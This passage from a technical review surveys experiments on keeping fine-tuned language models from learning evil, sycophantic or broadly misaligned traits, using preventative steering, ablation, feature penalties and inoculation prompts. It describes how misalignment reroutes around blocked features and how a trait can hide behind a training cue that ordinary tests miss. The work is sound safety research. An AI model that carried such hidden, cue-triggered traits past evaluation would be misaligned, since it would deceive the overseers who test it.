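Grant and colleagues tested this on a model that had already reached an evil score of 91.7. After further undefended training on the same data, it scored 91.4. Steering at ε = 2 made the final score 61.0 points lower, while the prompt bank made a difference of only 0.7 points. The reduction from steering grew with its strength, from 8.9 points at ε = 0.5 to 88.4 at ε = 9. At each strength, the reduction was within 2.8 points of the increase that steering prevented in a model that started without the trait. In the toy model, p + q likewise ends at 1 − s wherever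 it starts.

The result doesn't depend on the researchers' choice to compute the loss on the user's text as well as the answers. When they computed it on the answers only, a model that had scored 91.6 before further training ended at 92.5 without a defence, 44.2 with steering and 89.9 with prompts.

Steering and prompting contrast less sharply in models that have learned the trait less thoroughly. One model started at 34.3 and fell to 30.3 with further undefended training, to 25.5 with a single fixed prompt (averaged over six prompts), and to 2.1 with steering. In two models with a shorter first round of training, single prompts lowered the score by 8.7 and 10.4 points relative to undefended training. Those runs also used different random seeds, so the shorter training may not be the only reason for the larger reductions.

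The gradients may explain this. In the model that started at 34.3, the signal was already slightly attenuating without a defence, at −0.0039. Single prompts lowered it to between −0.0062 and −0.0139, and the steering vector lowered it to −0.0414. Prompts can therefore also reverse the signal, but much more weakly. Grant and colleagues suggest that a prompt can act only on the remaining loss, which shrinks as the trait becomes familiar, whereas a vector creates new error. The measurement distinguishes steering from prompting better than it distinguishes one prompt from another. Among the single prompts in these experiments, a more attenuating signal did not go with a larger reduction.

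If steering creates an error of its own, it should also lower a trait that the training data don't teach. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on sound medical answers and on answers the model had generated itself. Neither dataset increased evil, sycophancy or hallucination, but with steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, barely changed. The self-generated answers are especially good evidence because they contained no new unwanted behaviour that steering could have kept the model from learning.

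Grant and colleagues found a similar result when they trained a model on optimistic answers. The model scored 77.7 for optimism before training and 88.7 after undefended training. Steering during training lowered the score to 67.5, below the original, while prompts left it at 78.5. Steering against a useful tendency during training could therefore leave a model with less of it than it had before.

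A vector can protect a model from learning a trait even if adding it doesn't visibly produce that trait. In the smaller Qwen3-4B model, adding a "pirate" vector at ε = 3 to the original model gave a pirate-speech score of only 0.1. Adding the same vector during training on pirate answers cut the final score from 95.2 to 2.5, whereas a random vector of equal length left it at 89.2. The pirate vector also reversed the training signal. It may still have made pirate words somewhat more likely without the model ever producing them.

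### Predicting the result before training

The cosine can be computed without a training run, so it could help a trainer choose a vector. Grant and colleagues tried this by using the evil vector against sycophancy and the sycophancy vector against evil. In the original model, the evil vector at ε = 5 made the signal strongly attenuating along both trait directions. The sycophancy vector did so only along the sycophancy direction, and the signal along the evil direction at layer 20 stayed amplifying, at 0.007. They therefore predicted that the evil vector would defend against both traits and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

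Training broadly confirmed this. At ε = 5, the evil vector lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. The two vectors have similar lengths at this layer, so steering strength doesn't explain the difference. But the evil vector was less efficient than the sycophancy vector at reducing sycophancy. At ε = 1.5, it lowered sycophancy to 80.6, compared with 56.2 for the sycophancy vector.

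The measurement has also held up for other traits and models. The table gives the signal before training and the trait score afterwards. The first seven rows are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the last three are for the evil trait in other models. Steering strengths and numbers of prompts vary between rows because, where possible, the researchers matched the two defences by how much they interfered with learning a harmless style.

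| Trait or model | Signal, undefended | Signal, steered | Score, undefended | Score, steered | Score, prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Sycophancy | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 |
| Hallucination | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 |
| Pirate speech | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All capitals | 0.0055 | −0.0238 | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
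| Optimism | 0.0062 | −0.0331 | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Spanish | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 79.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0186 | −0.0233 | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.0112 | −0.0248 | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0034 | −0.0646 | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 |

With steering, the signal was attenuating for all six traits other than Spanish, in all four models. For sycophancy, the signal was already attenuating without steering, and steering only strengthened the attenuation. The model still learned sycophancy without a defence, and steering prevented much of it, so steering can help even when the original signal isn't amplifying.

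Steering blocked Spanish completely without reversing the signal, which seems to contradict the account. The choice of strength, ε = 2, may explain this. The signal was negative at ε = 1.5 (−0.0923) and at ε = 3 (−0.0534), but ε = 2 falls in a narrow range where attenuating and amplifying examples cancel. The cosine describes the effect of a small change around one setting, so measuring it at only one strength can mislead a trainer.

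The size of the reversal poorly predicts how well steering defends the model. Among the four models trained on evil data, Llama-3.1-8B had by far the most attenuating signal but still had an evil score of 55.8 after steering. Qwen2.5-7B had the least attenuating signal and the lowest score, 33.3. The cosine is even less useful for comparing steering with prompts, because prompts defended better in several rows despite changing the signal less.

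The measurement also misses some large differences among prompts. In a separate sycophancy experiment, training with nine prompts, each used alone, left an average score of 5.6, while training with banks of three, four and five prompts left scores of 41.1, 52.6 and 79.5. Before training, the banks' signals fell within the range of the single prompts' signals. The measurement averages over the prompts in a bank, so it can't capture the effect of changing the prompt from one example to the next.

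For steering, the cosine seems more useful for rejecting a vector than for approving one. When the training signal still amplified evil under the sycophancy vector, the vector gave little protection, and checking neighbouring steering strengths would have revealed the Spanish exception. But a vector can reverse the signal and still protect only weakly, as happened with hallucination.

### The trouble with hallucination

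On Qwen2.5-7B, the hallucination signal reversed at a steering strength (ε) of about 1.14, but even at ε = 9, steering lowered the final hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Grant and colleagues also found that steering did not reduce hallucination in a model that had already learned to hallucinate.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a separate test, reported in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on hallucinated answers while steering at strengths up to 3. At the highest strength, the hallucination score was still 77.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, 94.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 70.0% in Qwen2.5-14B. They steered Qwen2.5-7B at layer 16, whereas Grant and colleagues used layer 20, so the weak result isn't limited to one layer. Sycophancy fell further in two of the models, to 59.8% and 27.9%, but stayed at 76.4% in the largest.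 Each figure comes from a single run without a confidence interval, and the researchers chose the layers for the largest model by scaling up from the smaller one.

Steering failed in a different way on Qwen3-4B. The training signal along the hallucination direction was already attenuating before steering, and it remained so at every strength up to 12 and at all five layers tested. Steering at ε = 3 left hallucination at 98.5, compared with 99.2 in undefended training, while prompts reduced it to 56.3. Grant and colleagues count this as a successful forecast because there was no amplifying signal for steering to reverse. Here they averaged the gradients over tokens before computing the cosine with the vector, so its size isn't comparable with the values in the table.

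An attenuating signal in data that teach hallucination suggests that the model doesn't learn hallucination along that vector. The researchers found a clearer example of a bad vector in the same model, Qwen3-4B. When they told it to play an evil character, the judge found none of its 1,000 answers evil, and nearly all were refusals. The vector computed from those answers therefore separated refusals from normal replies, and steering with it gave no protection. The researchers then recomputed the vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on evil answers written by Qwen2.5-14B, and steering with the new vector worked.

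The hallucination vector may also carry something other than hallucination, because steering along it affected refusals much more than hallucination. Tang and colleagues tested their models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72.3% of them after training on hallucinated answers without steering, but with only 4.4% after steering at strength 3. Most of this drop had occurred by strength 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96%.

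In one setting, though, steering has kept hallucination down. Chen and Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Steering brought its hallucination score back to the original level of about 20, but accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 79%. They steered at every layer, while the other two groups steered at one. Their training answers were also true, so hallucination was a side effect of the training, whereas the training answers in the other experiments contained invented claims. Steering at every layer while training on invented answers would show which of these differences matters.

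## Does ablation work by closing a pathway?

Ablation during training removes the direction that preventative steering adds, so the two methods may well work differently. According to the blocked-pathway explanation, the ablated subspace can't affect the output or receive gradient, so training can't use it to lower the loss. The model then has to learn the task without that subspace, and the trait shouldn't spread beyond the task.

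### Both ends of the pathway

Write P for UUᵀ, the projection onto the unwanted subspace. In the forward pass, ablation replaces the residual stream vector h with

h′ = (I − P)h

The derivative of h′ with respect to h is I − P, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = (I − P) ∂L/∂h′

For example, suppose h = (3, 4) and we ablate the first axis. Later layers then receive h′ = (0, 4). If the gradient at h′ is (0.5, −0.2), the gradient at h is (0, −0.2).

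These equations limit what the weights on either side of the ablation can learn. Suppose a matrix W in an earlier layer writes Wx into the residual stream. Its gradient is (∂L/∂h)xᵀ, whose columns are all multiples of ∂L/∂h. Since ∂L/∂h is zero along the ablated subspace, a plain gradient step can't make W write more into that subspace. A later matrix that reads h′ has a gradient with h′ᵀ as a factor. Since h′ is also zero along the subspace, this matrix can't learn to respond to the trait direction either.

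But the block is local. Later layers can write the same direction again, and earlier layers can still use it among themselves, so trainers often ablate at several layers. Riché and colleagues re-implemented CAFT to compare it with their adapters, and used a separate subspace for each selected layer. Casademunt and colleagues had found the directions by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning on the task data. Riché and colleagues instead used the activation differences that their inoculation adapter causes, so that CAFT and the adapter drew on the same data from outside the task.

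*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) summarises the original CAFT results, in which ablating directions from principal component analysis (PCA) reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. But a projection changes both the activations and the gradients, and these results don't show which change is responsible for the reduction.

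### Deleting activations or deleting gradients

Casademunt and colleagues later separated the two changes in an informal follow-up on the Qwen and Mistral models, again with PCA directions. Let sg(·) mark a quantity that the backward pass treats as a constant. The three versions can then be written as

full ablation: h′ = h − Ph

activations only: h′ = h − sg(Ph)

gradients only: h′ = h − Ph + sg(Ph)

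Deleting only the activations gives the same forward pass as full ablation, but the whole gradient still reaches h. Deleting only the gradients leaves the forward pass unchanged because the last two terms cancel. Their derivatives don't cancel, so the gradient loses its component in the subspace.

In one of the two models, deleting only the activations worked nearly as well as full ablation. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all compared with undefended training, but deleting only the gradients recovered most of the effect of full ablation. Casademunt concluded that ablation sometimes works like preventative steering but has a further effect that dominates in other cases, and left open what determines which effect dominates.

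The second model fits the blocked-pathway explanation well. Its forward pass included everything it would in undefended training, so the protection can't have come from a change in what the model had to learn. The first model is harder to explain this way, because it was protected even though the trait direction still received its full gradient.

In the toy model, deleting the activations but not the gradients made the trait five times as strong as in undefended training, but neither language model behaved this way. The toy model has only one other way to reduce the error, which is slow, whereas a language model has many, so its loss may fall before the deleted component has grown much.

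### Zero is not a neutral value

Deleting a component sets it to zero, which may be far from its usual value. A trainer could just as well set it to any other constant c in the subspace:

h′ = (I − P)h + c

The derivative is I − P for every c, so the choice of c doesn't affect how the projection blocks the gradient. But adding c does affect the average activation, which shifts by c − Pμ, where μ is the average of h. This shift is zero when c = Pμ, which is called mean ablation. When c = 0, the average shifts by −Pμ, so the model trains with a hidden steering vector.

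This shift can be large. Grant and colleagues measured an average component of −22.9 along the evil direction when the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processed evil training examples. They didn't ablate this component, but setting it to zero would have moved the average activation 22.9 units towards evil, four times as far as undefended training moved it. Zero-ablating an evil direction could therefore push activations towards evil during training, much as preventative steering does.

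If the usual component is positive, zero-ablation pushes away from the trait. In the toy model, this push is a negative supply. With s = −0.5, training ends at p = 1.2 and q = 0.3, above the undefended values of 0.8 and 0.2. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a similar result from Drake and Eberstadt. They steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misalignment direction throughout fine-tuning, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. They ran each condition once. But projecting the direction out reduced misalignment in both models they tried.

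Another researcher who discussed the follow-up with Casademunt predicted that hidden steering would explain the difference between the models. On this view, zero-ablation pushed towards misalignment in the model where deleting activations was enough, and away from it or in an unrelated direction in the other model. Casademunt had not checked this by steering the finished models, but had tried steering during training with the average projection of the CAFT directions over the training data, and described the results as consistent with the prediction. A run with mean ablation would be a cleaner test, because mean ablation removes the average push and still blocks the gradient.

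The same researcher suggested, as pure speculation, a rule for choosing between steering and mean ablation. If the original model already has circuitry that turns the trait direction into bad behaviour, as seems to happen in emergent misalignment, steering makes sense, because adding the vector produces the behaviour and leaves the model less to learn. If the circuitry doesn't exist yet, mean ablation could make it harder for training to build. The rule is also hard to apply from behaviour alone. Grant and colleagues' pirate vector protected Qwen3-4B even though adding it to the original model produced hardly any pirate speech.

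Casademunt had a similar view. Thinking about misalignment may help a model so much with insecure code that supplying those thoughts during training works better than blocking them. If the data contains a misleading correlation, a trainer may prefer to stop the model from using that information at all, but then has to find every direction that carries the concept.

### Why deleting one gradient direction does so little

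If blocking the gradient were enough in general, deleting the gradient along a trait direction should protect a model without any other defence. Grant and colleagues tried this on evil training data. With g as the negative gradient at one token and v as the evil direction scaled to length 1, they replaced g with

g − (gᵀv)v

at every token and after all 28 layers, and left the forward pass alone. After one epoch, the evil score was 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the deletion. Coherence didn't change either. So although forcing the component to be attenuating had nearly prevented the trait, merely removing it did not.

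Nadaf found a similar contrast with a larger subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the subspace, Nadaf had the original model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Projecting the subspace out of the activations during training on harmful advice reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Projecting it out of the weight gradient left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% in the matching run without a defense.

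| Experiment | What the researchers deleted during training | Broad misalignment or trait score |
|---|---|---|
| Casademunt and colleagues, one model | Activations only | Nearly as low as with full ablation |
| Casademunt and colleagues, other model | Activations only | No reduction |
| Casademunt and colleagues, other model | Gradients only | Most of the reduction from full ablation |
| Nadaf | Activations, by projection | 27.7% to 0.0% |
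| Nadaf | Weight gradient only | 26.7% to 26.6% |
| Grant and colleagues | Activation gradient along one direction | 90.0 to 89.6 |

Deleting the gradient worked in one of Casademunt's models and failed in the other two experiments. The number of directions deleted may be one reason. Casademunt and colleagues deleted a subspace, while Grant and colleagues deleted a single direction, so their model could still learn the trait through any other directions that carry it. But Nadaf also deleted a subspace of the gradient, so the number of directions can't be the only reason.

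The source of the directions may matter more. Casademunt pointed out that deleting gradients works only if the trainer knows which subspace fine-tuning will change. CAFT's PCA directions come from a model that has already learned the bad behaviour, so they describe that change. Grant and colleagues' direction comes from answers that do or don't show evil, and Nadaf's subspace comes from descriptions of the speaker. Both describe how the original model represents a character, but fine-tuning may strengthen that character by other means. Steering depends less on the source of the direction, since any vector that produces similar misalignment could reduce what the model has to learn.

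Nadaf's other experiments support the same conclusion. In one, updates could write only into the persona subspace, and misalignment still reached 11.5%, so the model can learn the trait through that subspace but doesn't need to. In another, Nadaf derived weight directions from the updates of published misaligned models and prevented training from writing along them. This lowered the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers by 0.541 on a log-probability scale, compared with 0.149 for random directions. The effect is small, and it was borderline when Nadaf treated each prompt as one observation (p = 0.052). The rate of misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%. Still, the result weakly suggests that directions taken from real fine-tuning are better for blocking updates than directions taken from a persona.

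Deleting the gradient component along v also blocks less than the formula suggests. Grant and colleagues showed that weight updates need not move the activations along the activation gradient, so the activations can still move along v when the gradient has no component in that direction. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each weight's update separately, which can also turn an update back towards v. And because the forward pass still contains v, later layers can learn to respond to it more strongly, unless v is projected out of the activations.

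The largest difference may be the task. In insecure-code training, a model can learn the task and remain decent elsewhere. Grant and colleagues' training data consist of evil answers to open-ended questions, and the test uses similar questions. Even if blocking v made the model learn evil in a narrower way, the model would still score highly. Likewise, ablating p in the toy model leaves the full behaviour on the training task. The score of 89.6 is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that deleting one gradient direction prevents a trait than against the claim that blocking can keep a trait from spreading. To separate these claims, one could train the same model on insecure code in two separate runs, deleting the gradient along CAFT's directions in one and along a persona vector in the other.

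Nadaf's activation projection raises a different problem for the blocked-pathway explanation. Blocking should have strengthened the narrow behaviour, but the projection also stopped the model from learning it, and the score for following the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. General damage to the assistant is an unlikely cause, because using a random subspace of the same rank left broad misalignment at 27.5%, and removing the overlap between the persona subspace and a direction for ordinary assistant behaviour didn't change the result.

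Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser on one subject may be part of the persona that the subspace carries, so the projection would have closed the narrow pathway along with the general one. Hidden steering would also explain why both behaviours disappeared, since supplying a trait weakens both. The random subspace doesn't rule out hidden steering, because Nadaf matched it for rank but not for how much of the activation it carries. The training loss could distinguish the two explanations. If the projection closed every route to the task, the loss should stay high throughout, whereas a supplied trait should lower it before the weights have changed.

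Nadaf also cautions that the narrow and broad scores are not independent. Both come from the same judge's alignment ratings, so anything that makes every answer more aligned automatically lowers the narrow score.

### BLOCK-EM: penalising the features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) presents a softer way to block a pathway. It adds a penalty to the loss whenever training strengthens selected features beyond their level in the original model. This avoids hidden steering because nothing is added to or removed from the forward pass. If the method works, it must do so by restricting what the model learns.

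Their main experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. To choose features, they first fine-tune a model on bad financial advice until it is broadly misaligned. They then compare its activations with the original model's on 44 prompts and keep the 250 features that rose most and the 250 that fell most.

They then steer with each of these features. Steering with a useful feature should make the original model more misaligned in one direction and the misaligned model less misaligned in the opposite direction. For the best candidates, they try a range of strengths and compare the features at the greatest strength that keeps incoherent answers to 10% or less. The final set has 20 features.

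The steering tests matter because penalising 20 random features didn't reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 with the largest activation changes reduced it only partly. Many features evidently change during fine-tuning without causing the misalignment.

Let K⁺ be the selected features that rise with misalignment and K⁻ those that fall. For feature k, write zₖ for its activation in the model under training and zₖ⁰ for its activation in a frozen copy of the original model reading the same text. The penalty, averaged over the answer tokens, is

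L_block = mean [ Σ_{k∈K⁺} max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ_{k∈K⁻} max(0, zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² ]

and training minimises

L = L_task + λL_block

where λ sets the strength. If a feature in K⁺ has activation 0.2 in the original model and 0.5 in the trained one, it adds 0.09 to the penalty at that token. At 0.1 it adds nothing, because the penalty applies only to movement towards misalignment. Shuffling the features between K⁺ and K⁻ weakened the protection considerably.

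Without the penalty, fine-tuning on bad financial advice produced 40% misaligned answers on a separate set of 29 prompts. The rate was 21% with λ = 1,000 and 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the higher setting 12% of answers were incoherent. With the layers after layer 20 frozen, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% while incoherence stayed close to its original level.

The features found with financial advice also reduced emergent misalignment when the training data contained bad health, legal, career, educational or automotive advice or vulnerable code. Averaged over six training domains, λ = 13,000 reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, lowered performance on the training task by 4.14% in relative terms, and raised incoherence by 2.72 percentage points. The training task is to produce the bad advice or code, so the model still learned the narrow behaviour without most of the broad misalignment.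 Replications on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gave similar results.

This is the best evidence so far that training can find a narrow solution when something blocks the broad one. Zhang and colleagues had searched through learning-rate schedules without finding a narrow solution. During BLOCK-EM training, the task loss fell at about the usual rate while the penalty stayed close to zero. Blocking a larger set of 42 features improved task performance in the six-domain comparison, as the blocked-pathway explanation predicts. The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 40.37% in the text and 24.65% in a caption for the same setting.

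As Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised more features, going from 1 to 20, misalignment fell, with a sharp drop at about 13. Penalising only the three features added just before that drop had little effect. The protection therefore seems to come from covering enough of the routes to misalignment, and Grant and colleagues' single direction could cover far too few.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with inoculation prompts, preventative steering, steering at inference, and a penalty on differences between the trained and original models' output probabilities. BLOCK-EM removed more misalignment than all of these at a comparable level of task performance. But the comparison favours a blocking method, because models score higher if they keep giving bad advice in the training domain. Preventative steering and inoculation prompts supply the bad behaviour during training and are expected to weaken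 it everywhere, including in that domain. A trainer who wants a model to learn a useful skill from flawed data without the bad advice could rank the methods differently.

### Misalignment returns with longer training

All of these results come from one epoch of training. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. After two epochs at λ = 3,000, it reached about 32%. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again, and the model had apparently learned the trait some other way.

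The toy model doesn't predict this. If we add a penalty λp² to its loss, p rises at first and then falls back towards 0 as q approaches 1, because p = 0 and q = 1 is the only solution with neither error nor penalty. Longer training should therefore improve the protection, and can harm it only if there is another general pathway that the penalty doesn't cover. When pathways grow in proportion to their size, such a pathway can start too small to notice and become important later, as long as some error remains to drive its growth.

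Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three ways the model could have got around the penalty. The autoencoder's features might have changed meaning during training, so that the penalty no longer applied to the right ones. The layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce misalignment from harmless activations. Or the earlier layers might have learned to encode the same information in other directions at layer 20.

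Drift seems unlikely, because the autoencoder continued to reconstruct the layer's activations well. This evidence is indirect, since accurate reconstruction doesn't prove that each feature kept its meaning. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the layers up to 20, so it didn't depend on changes to the later layers either.

Activation patching gave more direct evidence. As the misaligned model generated its answer, the researchers replaced its layer-20 activation at each new token with the one the original model computed from the same text. The later layers kept their altered weights, but misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. So the later layers couldn't produce the behaviour without some signal from layer 20. Patching only the prompt tokens reduced misalignment more at early layers than at later ones, which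 also suggests that the change begins at or before the blocked layer. However, the patch on generated tokens replaced the whole activation, so it doesn't show which directions carry the signal.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for those directions by repeating their feature search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They found 20 new features at the same layer that could still produce or reduce misalignment. They scored each feature by adding the misalignment it can induce in one model to the amount it can remove from the other. The new features averaged 14%, compared with 24% for the original 20. Training therefore most likely rerouted the misalignment through parts of layer 20 that the penalty didn't cover.

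Penalising an expanded set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment consistently lower during longer training. But large sets tended to reduce task performance, and combining them with a large λ could destabilise training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu suggest blocking at several layers or adjusting λ during training. Moving the penalty to the final layer worked much worse, although the autoencoder they used there was made for a different version of the model.

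A trainer could also stop before misalignment returns, as Schreiber and Goldstein recommend for undefended training. They see CAFT and similar methods as possible additions to early stopping. They note that researchers had tested each existing defence on at most two models, none larger than 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment to be less consistent in that size range. How long a block lasts could differ in larger models.

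Editing the weights after training meets similar obstacles. Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream in a misaligned model, then extracted the subspace again from the model's activations. About 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one the edit was supposed to remove, and bringing out misalignment took no larger a push along the new subspace than before the edit. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports that models whose refusal behaviour had been ablated in the weights partly regained it after fine-tuning, though judging by the title, fine-tuning did not reverse the edit itself.

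## Does the model only tie the trait to a cue?

A model that appears to have lost a trait on every ordinary test may still show it when something in the prompt resembles the training data. The conditionalization explanation predicts this. The vector, prompt or deletion accompanies every training example, so the model can learn to show the trait only when that cue is present. When the cue is removed, the model stops showing the trait but still has it in its weights. Ordinary tests don't include the cue, so they can't distinguish this model from one without the trait.

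### Any fixed cue, or a relevant one?

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call a behaviour conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the pattern brings it out much more strongly than varied prompts without the pattern do. They distinguish two forms. In the indiscriminate form, the model ties everything it learns, including wanted traits, to whatever fixed pattern appears in the training prompts. The cue pathway in the toy model works this way. In the selective form, the meaning of the cue matters. An instruction to be evil already makes evil answers more likely, so the model quickly learns to connect the two and is under little training pressure to become evil in general. Traits that the instruction doesn't mention generalise as usual.

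Selective conditionalization is close to explaining away, since both require a relevant cue. But under conditionalization, training links the cue to the trait in the weights, so the cue should bring out more of the trait than it did in the original model.

Riché and Warncke looked for the indiscriminate form by repeating and extending seven experiments by Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues. Each experiment pairs a wanted trait with an unwanted one. They compared a fixed inoculation prompt with many rephrasings, often thousands, and with irrelevant statements, such as a fact about honey or the rotation of Venus. They also checked that the irrelevant statements brought out neither trait before training.

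The irrelevant statements strongly suppressed traits in one experiment, which used about 10,000 answers showing two styles at once, such as French and playfulness. They moderately suppressed traits in the experiments on bad medical advice, insecure code, reward hacking and online persuasion. In the Spanish and capital letters experiment, they made both traits generalise better. The seventh experiment, on code that cheats its tests, was inconclusive.

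Fixed inoculation prompts weakened both the wanted and the unwanted trait in six of the seven experiments. Rephrasing the prompts usually restored the wanted trait, but in most cases it also restored much of the unwanted one. An exception was the experiment where the wanted trait was French and the unwanted trait was capital letters, in which rephrasing restored only the French. A neutral prompt could also serve as a cue. Models trained on insecure code under Qwen's default system prompt and tested under "You are a helpful assistant" showed less emergent misalignment than models trained and tested under "You are a helpful assistant".

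These results have several weaknesses. Each data point comes from a single random seed, and the models are fairly weak. In the emergent misalignment experiments, the "wanted" trait is the narrow bad behaviour itself, so the two traits are hard to separate. Some inoculation prompts, such as an instruction to give harmful medical advice, also describe everything the data teach. A prompt like that can stop nearly all learning without any conditionalization, as s = 1 does in the toy model. The results of rephrasing are ambiguous too, because rephrasing removes the fixed pattern but may also slow the learning of a selective link. Riché and Warncke conclude that indiscriminate conditionalization accounts for part of the published effect, but they can't say how much.

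### Cues that have nothing to do with evil

Grant and colleagues found that arbitrary cues gave almost no protection. They trained models on evil answers while steering with either a random vector or a sycophancy vector, both scaled to the length of the evil vector. These models kept 98% and 95% of the undefended model's evil score, respectively, compared with 36% for the evil vector. Models trained with a single prompt containing random sentences kept 97% on average, and those trained with neutral instructions kept 95%. The random vector was strong enough to serve as a cue, since it raised the original model's average loss on evil data from 3.70 to 3.94, almost as much as the evil vector, which raised it to 3.97.

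Sycophancy prompts were less consistent. On average, 66% of the evil score remained, but scores ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the prompt. In a separate run, one of these prompts held the trait to 6% of its undefended level after one epoch but 55% after three, which means much of its protection was only a delay.

Controls for other methods gave similar results. Riché and colleagues replaced their inoculation adapter with a frozen adapter of the same size but random weights, and it protected the model no better than training with no defense. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait somewhat reduced both the wanted and the unwanted trait, which may be due to conditionalization. The nearest equivalent for ablation is Nadaf's control, which projected out a random subspace and left misalignment almost unchanged.

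Irrelevant prompts worked for Riché and Warncke but not for Grant and colleagues, and the amount of data may be one reason. Riché and Warncke found that suppression grew with dataset size in their experiment on paired styles, and Grant and colleagues used less than half as many examples. But Riché and Warncke saw no clear trend when they varied the size of the Spanish and capital letters dataset. Another reason may be how similar the test was to the training data. Grant and colleagues trained and tested on similar open-ended questions, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect that has to carry over to unrelated questions, and it may be easier to suppress.

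*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a cue needs a meaning. The researchers added a new token, a "quarantine" marker, to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model. During midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the model on about 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. They then fine-tuned it on risky advice under a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the marker.

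A model that had read documents covering several kinds of unsafe behaviour gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that hadn't. Its average misalignment across six broader tests was 17%, compared with 41%. Fine-tuning with the same system prompt but without the documents gave no protection. Harmless styles in the same data, such as German or Shakespearean prose, still carried over to some degree. The cue therefore protected the model only after the documents had given the cue a meaning, which counts against the indiscriminate form. However, the method did no better than ordinary inoculation prompts, and the result didn't replicate reliably in models of 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family.

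### One prompt or several

The prompt's relevance to the trait doesn't fully explain the protection either. When Grant and colleagues used one fixed evil prompt throughout training, the model's final evil score was 1.7. When they drew each example's prompt at random from a bank of three, the score was 31.6, and with a bank of ten it was 75.7. Every prompt in the banks asks for evil, so the number of prompts should matter little if protection depended only on how well the prompt accounts for an evil answer. A single wording is easier to learn as a cue than a changing one. Weaker prompts in the banks probably don't explain the gap, since nine sycophancy prompts had each worked well alone, but banks of them worked poorly.

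In a second experiment on how much a fixed prompt can capture, Grant and colleagues converted the evil answers to capital letters, so the data taught a harmless style along with the trait. The toy model predicts that a cue pathway weakens both the style and the trait, while supplying evil weakens only the trait.

| Defence during training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
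| One evil prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Bank of three evil prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Bank of ten evil prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Evil vector, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Evil vector, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Evil vector, ε = 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |

The fixed evil prompt blocked the capitals as thoroughly as the evil, and a single prompt that asked only for capitals kept the evil score to 18% of its undefended level. Explaining away can't produce the second result by itself, because an instruction about capital letters doesn't account for malice. Tying the trait indiscriminately to any prompt can't produce it either, because neutral instructions and random facts left at least 92% of the evil in every version of the experiment. Once a prompt accounts for part of the data, the model seems to tie much of the rest to it as well.

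How much a prompt captures depends on the training recipe. Tan and colleagues use a smaller adapter, a higher learning rate and a single epoch, compute loss only on the answers, and use the inoculation prompt as the system prompt. Under that recipe, the model retained 79% of the evil trait with the capitals prompt and 39% of the capitals trait with the evil prompt. Longer training also made the bank of three more selective, raising the retained capitals from 9% after one epoch to 51% after three. These comparisons again rest on one seed per condition.

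### The system prompt as part of the cue

Removing the intervention after training can leave other parts of the training context, such as the system prompt, in place. Grant and colleagues trained and tested their models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and the score of the model trained with the prompt bank fell from 31.6 to 1.2. The undefended model's score fell only from 91.7 to 85.0.

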